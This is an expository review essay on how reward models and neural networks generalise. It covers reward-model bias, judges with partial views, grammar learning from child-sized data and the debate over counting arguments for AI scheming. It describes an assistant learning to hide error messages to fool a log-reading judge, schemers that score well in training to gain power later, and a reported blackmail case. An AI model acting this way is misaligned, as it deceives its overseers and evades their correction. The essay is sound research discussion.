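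In psychology, "agency" covers individual goals, with words like "success", "ability" and "freedom", while "communion" covers relationships, with words like "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers used a dictionary of these words to compare ten leading open reward models on 54 versions of the question. Models built from Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built from Gemma did. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

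A Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model both gave high scores to words about communion, such as "love", but the Gemma-based model favoured them more. On average, five of its ten highest-scoring words were about communion and none were about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based model.

The ten models also differed in size, developer and training data. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. The difference remained. It was widest at the start of training and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words like "families". With one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

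They then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The difference between the two models shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and largely disappeared at around 100,000. This threshold is approximate, because they trained one reward model per base model on each amount of data. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that other random seeds could have given somewhat different figures.

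A reward model built from Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, was an exception to this pattern. It favoured words of communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the others did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons and may have widened. The difference remained even with the largest amount of data the researchers tried.

A large difference also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have preserved the base model's preferences. The result therefore does not show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few for an ordinary reward model.

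They found the same contrast in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words before being turned into reward models. This makes pretraining a plausible source of the contrast. Pretraining can then influence a chatbot twice, because the chatbot and the reward model that scores it both start from a pretrained language model, which may be the same one.

The experiment shows that the same comparisons can produce different standards on questions they hardly cover. More comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, so the experiment does not show that the difference would remain with unlimited comparisons. How much this matters for values is less clear, because a reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" as a one-word answer may not favour advice to put a career before a marriage.

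### Judges who see only part of what happened

More comparisons won't always help. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, begin with a judge who sees everything an agent does and whose errors follow the Boltzmann model. Unlimited comparisons then fix the total reward of every course of action, except for a shared constant. (Potentials like those of the coffee robot can still alter the reward for single steps, but not which course of action is best.)

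They then consider an AI assistant that has to install two programs, while the judge sees only a log. The first installation succeeds, which is worth 1, and the second fails, which is worth −5. If the log shows the error, the judge knows the total is −4. But the assistant can use a command that hides error messages. The judge may then assume the assistant never attempted the second installation and value the result at 1. A learner that treats the judge's choices as accurate will learn to favour hiding errors, and more comparisons will reinforce this.

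Conversely, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious judge may assume the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce a long log to prove it did the work, even though the judge would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues prove that telling the learner what the judge saw and believed is sometimes enough to correct for this and sometimes not. Suppose the second installation succeeds, and the log looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. The judge thinks both equally likely and values the log at 6. The learner can infer that the two true values average 6, but they could be 6 and 6, or 10 for the honest installation and 2 for the other, or the reverse. The judge would make the same choices in each case. If the honest installation were worth 2 and the other 10, the assistant would have a reason to hide errors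 every time.

The same reasoning applies to any set of logs. A learner cannot distinguish two ways of valuing an agent's behaviour if they differ only by the same constant everywhere, or by changes that average to zero, given the judge's beliefs, for every log the judge could see. Some of these changes may be impossible because no reward function could produce them. In the example with long logs, ruling out the impossible changes removes the ambiguity completely, so a learner that knows the judge's beliefs can work out what the judge wants.

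In four small simulations, a learner that accounted for the judge's limited view found the best policy three times, once by luck, while an ordinary learner never did. But the researchers had specified the judge's beliefs. Real raters differ in what they suspect, and nobody has a complete list of their beliefs. It may be easier to show them the hidden parts of the log for at least some comparisons, which would give the learner a different kind of data.

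### Judges with different criteria

Judges may also want different things even when they see everything. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. They give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will learn to score this information low, although a minority of users badly need it.

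Suppose 80% of users are well off and gain 1 from essay tips and nothing from information about a grant. The other 20% gain 10 from the information and nothing from the tips. On average, the tips are worth 0.8 and the information is worth 2. But each user's choice counts once, however much is at stake, so the tips win 80% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward 1.4 higher for the tips. Users who all slightly preferred the tips but sometimes chose carelessly could produce the same 80%. If the comparisons are anonymous, collecting more of them for these two answers can't show which explanation is right.

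Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. Under this rule, an answer that most raters rank first can lose. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 72.5%, and it gets the highest reward. Without C, A would have won.

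Raters can also exploit this rule. If the 55% who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 45%, and A wins with 55%. A reward model cannot distinguish these false answers from an honest preference for C over B.

The raters' instructions can be hidden context too. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a widely used set of comparisons in which some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both is not given the instruction behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer rather than a single score. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted, as they do when someone tries to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. Ranking answers by the lower end of their ranges made the reward models much less likely to favour dangerous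 ones.

Developers can tell from a wide range that the judges' criteria conflict, but not which criterion should take priority. Scoring cautiously makes sense for dangerous requests, where a refusal usually does little harm. In the college example, cautious scoring could lead the chatbot to drop the information about the grant, because most users gain nothing from it. Recording each user's income would let the reward model separate the two groups, but the developers would still have to decide how to weigh a large benefit to a few students against a small benefit to many.

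## 2018 to 2026: grammar learned by neural networks from child-sized data

Developers can retrain a reward model on different comparisons if they suspect it has learned the wrong thing, but researchers can't retrain a child to test how children learn grammar. Since about 2001, a few linguists had tried testing claims about grammar learning on neural networks instead, and better networks later made this much more practical. A standard network has no grammar built in, and experimenters can choose every sentence it learns from. They can also train a hundred copies on the same sentences to see whether the copies agree.

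One general-purpose network that learned the rules adults follow from what children hear would refute the claim that learning them requires a bias specific to language. It would not show that children learn the same way, since they could have an innate constraint without needing it. A success would also mean little if the network had read far more than a child hears, or had relied on a cue such as "who is", as the word-pair model did. A failure would show only that one kind of network could not learn the rule from one kind of input.

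### Questions in an artificial English

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained neural networks to repeat statements or turn them into questions, using a miniature English of 66 words that they wrote. The training questions never came from statements with a clause inside the subject, so they fitted both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. The networks did see such statements in training, but only to repeat them. They were then tested on turning statements like "My walrus that will eat can giggle" into questions. The main-clause rule puts "can" at the front, while the first-auxiliary rule puts "will" there.

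The researchers tried six network designs that read a sentence one word at a time, and trained each on two versions of the language. They used 100 random starts for each combination, making 1,200 networks in total. Only one design strongly preferred the main auxiliary. All six chose it more often when the auxiliaries agreed with their subjects, like "do" and "does" in English. Agreement gives a learner another clue about which words belong together.

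Even the successful design got only about 3% of the questions completely right. In 24% of its answers, it put the correct auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, as in "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" Crain and Nakayama never heard a child make this mistake. So a network can choose the right first word without having learned the rule.

A larger study, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), added a second task to test whether any network had a general preference for structure. The networks had to put sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject, "zebra", and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". The training sentences again fitted both rules. One network design chose the main auxiliary in 78% of questions but made the verb agree with the nearest noun every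 time, so its success with questions did not come from a general preference for structure.

Only one network applied the structural rule on both tasks. It combined words into phrases and phrases into sentences, following tree diagrams of each sentence's grammar supplied by the researchers. The table compares it with networks that had only part of this help. The figures are for the median of 100 copies.

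| Network | Help with grammar | Main auxiliary in questions | Verb agrees with subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads word by word | None | 1% | 4% |
| Reads word by word | Brackets around each phrase | 35% | 0% |
| Follows a tree | Trees that ignore the grammar | 5% | 7% |
| Follows a tree | Correct trees | 99% | 94% |

A child has no such diagrams, so this result leaves open how children discover the phrases. McCoy and colleagues suggest that they might use intonation or meaning. The tree network could also learn the wrong rule. When its training examples clearly followed the first-auxiliary rule, it always picked the first word that rule requires. Data could therefore override its preference for the correct rule, whereas Chomsky had proposed that children never consider rules like the first-auxiliary rule.

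The study is also good evidence that learners given the same data can end up behaving differently. Networks with the same architecture differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, yet the rate at which they chose the main auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90%.

### Large texts and children's speech

Training on ordinary English first might give a network a preference for structural rules. Warstadt and Bowman (2020) tested this with BERT in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* They fine-tuned it to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted both a structural rule and a linear one. When the task was to recognise correct questions, all 20 fine-tuned copies followed the structural rule on more than 99% of the test pairs.

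BERT may already have learned which questions are correct from its pretraining text, which contained many of them. Another task is more informative because it used an arbitrary rule that BERT had no reason to learn in pretraining. The rule depended on whether the verb inside a clause like "who sang arias" is in the past tense. In the training sentences, this was always the first verb in the sentence, as in "The critic who sang arias praised a lady." In the test, it was the second, as in "The critic praised a lady who sang arias." The median copy still got more than 99% of the pairs right. BERT also usually followed the structural rule for words like "himself", but not for words like "any".

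So a network can acquire a bias towards structure from text, much as people in Ayars and Nichols's experiments acquired expectations about new rules from earlier ones. But BERT was trained on far more words than any child hears, and Warstadt and Bowman warned that this made it unclear what the result implied about children.

In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained two types of network to predict the next word in text from the CHILDES archive, using 9.6 million words that adults had said to children. American children hear an estimated 10 to 33 million words by the age of three. One type of network was the transformer, which is behind most current language models. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each network gave to six possible questions for statements like "The dog who has seen a boy did try."

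The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both types of network most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which moves the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main one. Two of the six options follow from purely structural rules: the correct question and the one with an extra auxiliary that children often produce. The networks chose one of these two 26% or 27% of the time, below the 33% expected from random choice.

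In a second experiment, the networks were trained to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs based on real questions to children. They chose the right first word for nearly all new pairs of the same kind. On statements where the two rules give different questions, they followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the main-clause rule. For some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule, and usually began the question with the same word wherever it stood in the statement.

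Yedetore and colleagues think this is evidence that children have a built-in preference for structure. They argue that if children's input contained clear evidence for the main-clause rule, the best general-purpose learners of text would probably have found it. This is reasonable, but networks may need more text than children for reasons unrelated to grammar. The networks also had only words, while a child hears intonation and can often see what people are talking about. The networks' task was easier in one respect, because their text was already divided into words, while children have to find the word boundaries in speech.

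### Removing every direct example

When a network learns a rule from ordinary text, it is hard to tell which sentences it learned the rule from. It may have used a handful of questions that directly support the rule, or it may have inferred the rule from other constructions. To find out, researchers can remove or rewrite every sentence that directly supports the rule, train a new network on the filtered text and test it on the missing construction. If the filter caught everything, a network that still gets the construction right must have used indirect evidence. Comparing it with a network trained on the unfiltered text shows how much the direct examples added.

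*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) reviews several studies of this kind. In one, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and language models still learned something about this rare construction from related ones.

In 2026, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied the method to four standard examples from the debate about innate grammar. Their set of tests, POSH-BENCH, contains 4,500 pairs of sentences like these:

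| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Can the man the boy did see explain? | Did the man the boy see can explain? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

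Linguists call part of a sentence an island if a question can't ask about something inside it. In the ungrammatical example, "who" stands for the person seen, which is inside the island "after seeing". Binding determines who words like "himself" can refer to. "Want to" can't be shortened to "wanna" when the question asks who will do the action, so "Who do you want to laugh?" is grammatical but can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

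The researchers prepared training texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range of estimates for what children hear by the age of five. About three quarters of each text was transcribed speech and the rest was simple writing. They also used a text of 100 million words, an estimate of what children hear by early adolescence. They made filtered and unfiltered versions of the three smaller texts but not of the largest.

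The filter removed questions with a clause inside the subject, and sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "himself". For islands and "wanna", the data had no direct examples to remove. The researchers designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little. It classed 0.22% of sentences as possible deciding questions, about seven times the share that Legate and Yang had found in speech to Nina. The researchers checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences that looked most likely to be deciding questions and found that none were.

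### What the networks learned from 10 million words

A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the average score of three transformers with different random seeds. The last column shows the score of a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four words before it.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | Transformer, 50 million words, filtered | Transformer, 100 million words, unfiltered | Simple model, 10 million words, filtered |
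|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 77.4% |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 45.3% |

The transformers trained on 10 million filtered words scored significantly above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that these generalisations require innate grammar.

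The simple model cannot represent the main-clause rule, because it processes only four words at a time, yet it did better than the transformer on questions and almost as well on "wanna". A model can therefore score 56% or 78% on these tests without the rule, which makes the evidence look weaker. Kam and colleagues found much the same problem in the word-pair study.

The transformers' score on islands is more impressive, but it is an average of three very different results. They got 94% right on pairs like "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?" A network could do this just by learning that "see that" is more common than "see whether". They got 74% right on pairs like the one about trusting Jack. They got only 37% right on pairs like "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" and "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", so they usually preferred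 the ungrammatical sentence.

The score on question formation, the oldest example in the debate, did not improve with more text. Even with 100 million unfiltered words, it was barely above chance. The largest text also had proportionally more writing and less speech than the others, so size was not the only difference. But the score did not rise between 10 and 50 million words either, where the mixture stayed about the same.

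Restoring the direct examples to the training data made little difference. With 50 million words, the transformers scored 53.8% on questions when trained without the examples and 54.1% when trained with them. Pullum and Scholz had disagreed with Legate and Yang about whether children hear enough of these questions, but these networks seem hardly able to use such examples at natural frequencies.

In the experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, children's accuracy on questions was 38% in a group aged about three to four and a half, and 80% in a group aged up to almost six. On binding, children's accuracy rose from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at six, while the transformers reached only 73% after 100 million words. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some of the children had to produce whole questions, which is much harder than choosing between two. Even so, the difference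 in how fast children and transformers improve is large.

The rule for questions does seem learnable from enough text. GPT-2, a 2019 model with the same design as the larger transformers in the study, had trained on 40 gigabytes of text and scored 79% on questions. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4 scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on the three types of question when asked which sentence was grammatical. Its training data probably also included linguists' discussions of this rule, which a child has not read. These results don't show whether a general learner can find the rule in the amount and kind of speech that a child hears.

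### Three added biases

If ordinary networks lack the right bias, researchers can try to add one. Yang and colleagues gave small transformers three kinds of help and trained them on 10 million words:

- Some networks first trained on strings of nested brackets, so that they met the idea of one unit inside another before they met any English.
- Some learned to direct their attention along the grammatical links between words, which a separate program had identified.
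- Some concentrated on the most recent words at first and gradually took in more, in imitation of a child's growing memory.

On three broad tests of English grammar, the networks with grammatical links did best, followed by those with a growing memory. The gains on POSH-BENCH were smaller and less consistent, and no single bias helped with everything. Grammatical links helped with binding and questions but not with islands. Combining the brackets with the growing memory did help with islands.

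This result counts against the idea that some built-in structure would be enough. In the miniature English, correct trees had raised the share of questions with the right auxiliary from 1% to 99%. But those trees controlled every step of the network's processing, while the grammatical links only influenced what the transformer attended to. Yang and colleagues also tried only one version of each bias, with fixed settings, so a better version might help more.

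### Why "two fluffy dogs" and not "fluffy two dogs"

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld had clearer success with word order. English speakers say "these two dogs" and "two fluffy dogs", not "two these dogs" or "fluffy two dogs". The adjective is closest to the noun, then the number, then "these". About 82% of the 576 languages in one survey use orders of this kind, including many that put the describing words after the noun. People also prefer such orders in made-up languages, even when they have only learned phrases with one describing word.

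The researchers recreated this situation with 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. They found about 148,000 sentences with phrases like "these two dogs" and split each one into versions with "these dogs" and "two dogs". They trained five networks at each of three sizes and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases. The smallest networks preferred the human-like order in 76% of the pairs, the middle-sized ones in 73% and the largest in 70%.

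One possible explanation is that adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numbers are, as "fluffy" is to "dogs", and that the networks put closely tied words next to each other. But predictions based on the strength of these ties matched the networks' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. Another possibility is that the networks learned from phrases like "the two dogs", which stayed in the text because the filter did not count "the" as a describing word. A network that treats "these" like "the" could learn from such phrases that "these" comes first. This would not explain why the networks also tended to put numbers before adjectives.

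The result shows that a general learner can acquire a common human preference without direct examples, though the networks learned from encyclopedia articles rather than speech to children. It does not show that people acquire the preference the same way. The networks' preference was strongest for "these" with a number, while people's is usually strongest for "these" with an adjective.

### Languages that no child could learn

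A rule that forms questions by moving a statement's fourth word to the front is easy to state, but no known language works this way. Chomsky holds that children could not acquire a language that did, at least not as they acquire ordinary languages. Linguists call such languages impossible. If neural networks learn them as easily as English, the networks lack whatever bias keeps such rules out of human languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that networks do learn them as easily, citing 2020 work by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers.

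In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues challenged the view that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as possible ones. They trained networks on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting words. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes using such experiments to study the boundary between possible and impossible languages, since raising children on an impossible language would be unethical.

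Shuffled text is hard for any learner that has to predict the next word, because its order contains fewer clues. A network's difficulty with it is therefore weak evidence of a human-like bias. A language with regular rules that depend on word position is a better test, but the results conflict. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, and its networks often did better on the impossible version. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported that networks learned languages with position-based rules less well than natural ones.

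*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also points out that nobody knows the full range of impossible languages. It argues that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of these languages is arbitrary because they do not explain what makes one language more impossible than another, such as breaking more rules. The evidence from people is also narrow, and comes largely from studies in which the brain's language areas became less active as people processed impossible structures.

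Even if networks learn impossible languages easily, it does not follow that they need innate grammar to learn English, since a learner can be flexible enough to acquire both. But that flexibility would not by itself explain why human languages have so much in common.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models learn grammar from text without the innate principles that Chomsky considered necessary, and that linguists should treat the models as serious theories of language. He acknowledged that the models had been trained on far more language than a child hears, but expected them to need less as they improved.

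The linguist Roni Katzir replied the same year, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, that a model built to predict text is not an account of how people's minds work. A language model gives each sentence a probability, but a grammatical sentence can be improbable and a common one can be ungrammatical. Katzir also objected that the models lack the biases that would explain why human languages share so many features.

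In a 2024 study with Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla, Katzir tested language models on exceptions to the rule about islands. For example, "Which report did you file without reading?" is acceptable even though "reading" is inside an island, because "which report" is also what the person filed. Yang and colleagues report that the models were not sensitive to such exceptions. But GPT-5.4 got more than 90% right on all nine sentence types in POSH-BENCH, so an argument that relies on language models' mistakes may not last. The objections about the amount of text and the missing biases do not depend on such mistakes.

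Piantadosi's supporters can now claim that a learner with no built-in grammar can acquire most of English grammar from a very large amount of text, and can sometimes get a construction right without having seen it. This rules out the strongest version of the argument for innate grammar, the claim that text alone could never be enough for such a learner. His supporters haven't shown that a child's input is enough, because networks trained on child-sized input have either preferred the wrong rule or scored little better than chance on the example that started the debate.

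Katzir and other defenders of innate grammar can claim that children learn this rule from much less language than any standard network has needed, so children must have some advantage. The experiments do not identify that advantage, which could be innate grammar, a general habit of applying what children learn about one construction to others, or the help they get from tone of voice and from knowing what the speaker means. Testing these explanations would require training networks on recordings of what children hear and see, then removing one source of information at a time.

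## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over counting the goals that fit the data

Researchers can find out which grammatical rule a network has learned by testing it on sentences where the rival rules give different answers. A capable AI system's goals are harder to test this way, because a system that recognises the test can give the expected answer whatever its goals are. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked how likely training is to produce what he calls a schemer. Such a system has a goal that reaches beyond its training, and it aims for high scores during training so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later.

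### Many goals that earn the same reward

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. The system can earn a high reward if its goal is gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals has to be fairly specific. A schemer can have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible for all time, and it will collect coins as long as this helps preserve its goal through training. So among the possible systems that earn a high reward, schemers seem to be the most numerous kind. According to the counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

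The counting argument about schemers accounts for selection by training, because it includes only goals that earn a high reward. A cruder version is that training will probably miss the intended goal because most possible goals differ from it. This leaves out how strongly training selects. Carlsmith compares it to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

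In the strict form of the argument, all of these goals are equally likely. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, a schemer would be practically certain. But if something in training favours the other goals, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals remaining, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds. Carlsmith notes that a large training run may have more than a million steps. He also compares the problem to guessing where Bob ate. Even if the city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the number of restaurants is a poor guide if Bob may prefer Mexican food.

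Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy form of the counting argument. In this form, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming in capable, goal-directed systems at about 25%, which he describes as a gut estimate.

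Both forms assume that scheming would work. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that if every schemer behaves the same way in training, nothing in training holds a schemer's particular goal in place. Its goal could drift from paperclips to staples without changing its score, in which case behaving well would not have protected its original goal.

### The same count applied to arithmetic

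Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the same reasoning would show that networks cannot learn to add. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. A function that fits those examples can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other additions, so almost all such functions get nearly every new sum wrong. The share that gets more than half right was too small for their software to calculate. Yet trained networks generalise to new sums.

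Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get almost all their training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. These networks' weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of the new examples right.

Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. For goals, the result depends on how we divide them up. Suppose wanting coins is the only goal that earns a high reward without scheming. The probability of scheming is then one half if we count all the high-reward scheming goals as one possibility, and higher if we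 count each of them separately.

| How we divide the possibilities | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Schemer, or not | 50% |
| Wants coins, paperclips, staples or happiness | 75% |
| The same, with 1,000 colours of paperclip counted separately | 99.9% |

The system and its training are the same in every row. I think this is a decisive objection to the strict form, which Carlsmith had already doubted.

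Belrose and Pope think the hazy form fails too, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. I find this less convincing. Before anyone had trained large networks, many researchers reasonably took overfitting seriously. Experiments then gave them a reason to expect something else. Carlsmith defended the hazy form in a later comment, arguing that if Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, we should at least take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food. The argument doesn't justify any particular probability, but it means that someone who dismisses scheming needs evidence about what training favours.

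### Counting programs instead of functions

Other researchers replied that the count should cover programs, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions. Simple functions tend to correspond to more settings, as the experiments with random weights suggested.

Counting programs that are 20,000 bits long shows the difference. A program that stores the 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits for them, which leaves at most 6,000 bits free to vary. If a program that adds needs 1,000 bits, the other 19,000 can be anything. There are then 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ versions of the adding program and at most 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the storing program, so this count correctly predicts that the learner will add.

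Counting programs might still favour schemers. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes compares two program fragments. One reads "the goal is helpfulness", and the other reads only "the goal is" and takes the random bits that follow as the goal. The second is shorter, and most ways of completing it give a goal nobody intended. A capable system with almost any such goal could get through training by scheming.

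Carlsmith points out that a capable system has to understand concepts such as honesty anyway, so making one of them its goal may only require pointing to it. If the system has 10,000 such concepts, a pointer takes about 13 bits. Leaving the goal open shortens the program by those 13 bits, which favours schemers by about 10,000 to 1. But a schemer also has to work out what training rewards and why good behaviour serves its goal. If that takes 20 more bits, the count favours the intended goal by about 100 to 1.

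Byrnes answers that any system powerful enough to worry about will already be able to plan and deceive, so it will have most of this machinery whatever its goal. He accepts that deception takes extra computation, but thinks this may be only very weak evidence against scheming. Whether to expect scheming therefore depends on differences of a few bits, which nobody knows how to measure in a real network. By this stage, the conclusion also depends less on counting than on what one assumes about the learner's preference for simple programs, as a reviewer of the essay objected.

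### Right answers for the wrong reason

Correct answers to new sums refute the count over functions, which predicts failure, but they are what the count over programs predicts. They don't show which goal a system has, because a schemer would add correctly too. The same is true of the evidence that language models follow instructions in languages their fine-tuning examples did not cover. To tell a schemer from a system with the intended goal, researchers need situations in which a schemer would gain by behaving differently, such as a real chance to escape supervision.

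Belrose and Pope object that this assumes a definite goal behind the behaviour. They defend a view they call goal reductionism, which holds that a goal is only a convenient summary of patterns in what a system does. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies, which are small black dots. As long as most black dots near the frog are flies, natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

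This is a good reason not to spread probability evenly over goals, as if a system had exactly one of them. But the underlying problem can be stated without mentioning goals. If black seeds start drifting past the frog, its life among flies may not determine whether it snaps at them. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which learned patterns of behaviour will dominate in situations unlike the training.

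They nevertheless put the probability that scheming will arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Showing that some arguments for scheming fail isn't enough to justify so low a figure. They also need evidence that networks are biased against scheming, which they only sketch. For instance, they say that networks tend to learn functions for which small changes in input produce only small changes in output, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. Unlike the counting argument, this one at least predicts that a system's behaviour should change gradually, if at all, as signs of supervision disappear.

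### "You Don't Get What You Train For"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the dispute to a wider public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the book's website, they write that an AI may pursue something its developers did not intend because "there are many ways to perform well in training". An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or more likely a mixture of many such things. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they say that a much more capable AI would pursue something that looks pointless to us and cause human extinction as a side effect.

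Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments to those of creationists, who calculate that hardly any possible proteins work and conclude that evolution could not have found the ones that do. The comparison is fair to the crude version of the argument, which ignores selection, but less fair to the barn example. Natural selection favours working proteins over broken ones, whereas the reward for red barns is the same whether the system loves bright colours or wants to do the job.

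A more useful answer is that networks generalise in fairly regular ways, so the difficulty is knowing which data will produce the behaviour one wants. The reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay cited CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the failure rare, although countless strange rules fit those levels too. On this view, it would be understandable if a system trained only to paint barns red came to love bright colours, and adding some barns to paint grey should largely remove that preference.

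*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that they offer no theory that data could test. That seems too strong, because they suggest that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough for two training runs to produce different ones. If so, networks trained on the same data should diverge, and the effects of changing the data should be hard to predict. If networks are more regular, they should mostly agree, and well-chosen examples should move all of them in the expected direction.

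Experiments have given mixed results. Langosco and colleagues' game agents behaved consistently across random seeds. The hundred copies of BERT all relied on shared words, but to very different degrees, and reward models from different pretraining runs often preferred different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that these systems are too weak to be good evidence about superhuman ones. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that a helpful AI and one with strange drives act alike in typical cases, so the edge cases matter most. They cite blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This case shows that good behaviour in typical cases did not carry over, but the cause could be the choice of data rather than chaotic training.

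The answer about data isn't especially reassuring either. Developers can easily add grey barns, but nobody has a list of the examples that would make a system care about people's welfare in every situation it might meet. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) limits its general statement of the argument to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Knowing how to choose the data would be such a reason.

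### When the right data are not enough

*You Are What You Eat* argues that training could miss the intended values even if they fit the data better than any others. Its hypothetical example is a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, for which the intended behaviour is the best fit. A simpler solution might follow the specifications in most cases and ignore rare cases. Watanabe's formula, which weighs a solution's average loss against its complexity, favours the simpler solution until there are enough examples.

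Suppose the shortcut fails in one case in 10,000 and each failure adds 1 to the loss, raising its average loss by 0.0001. If the intended solution's complexity is higher by 100, the shortcut remains more probable until there are about 17 million examples. If developers make the cases where the shortcut fails ten times as common, that number falls to about 1.4 million. Unlimited data would identify the intended values here, but a developer with a million examples would probably still get the shortcut.

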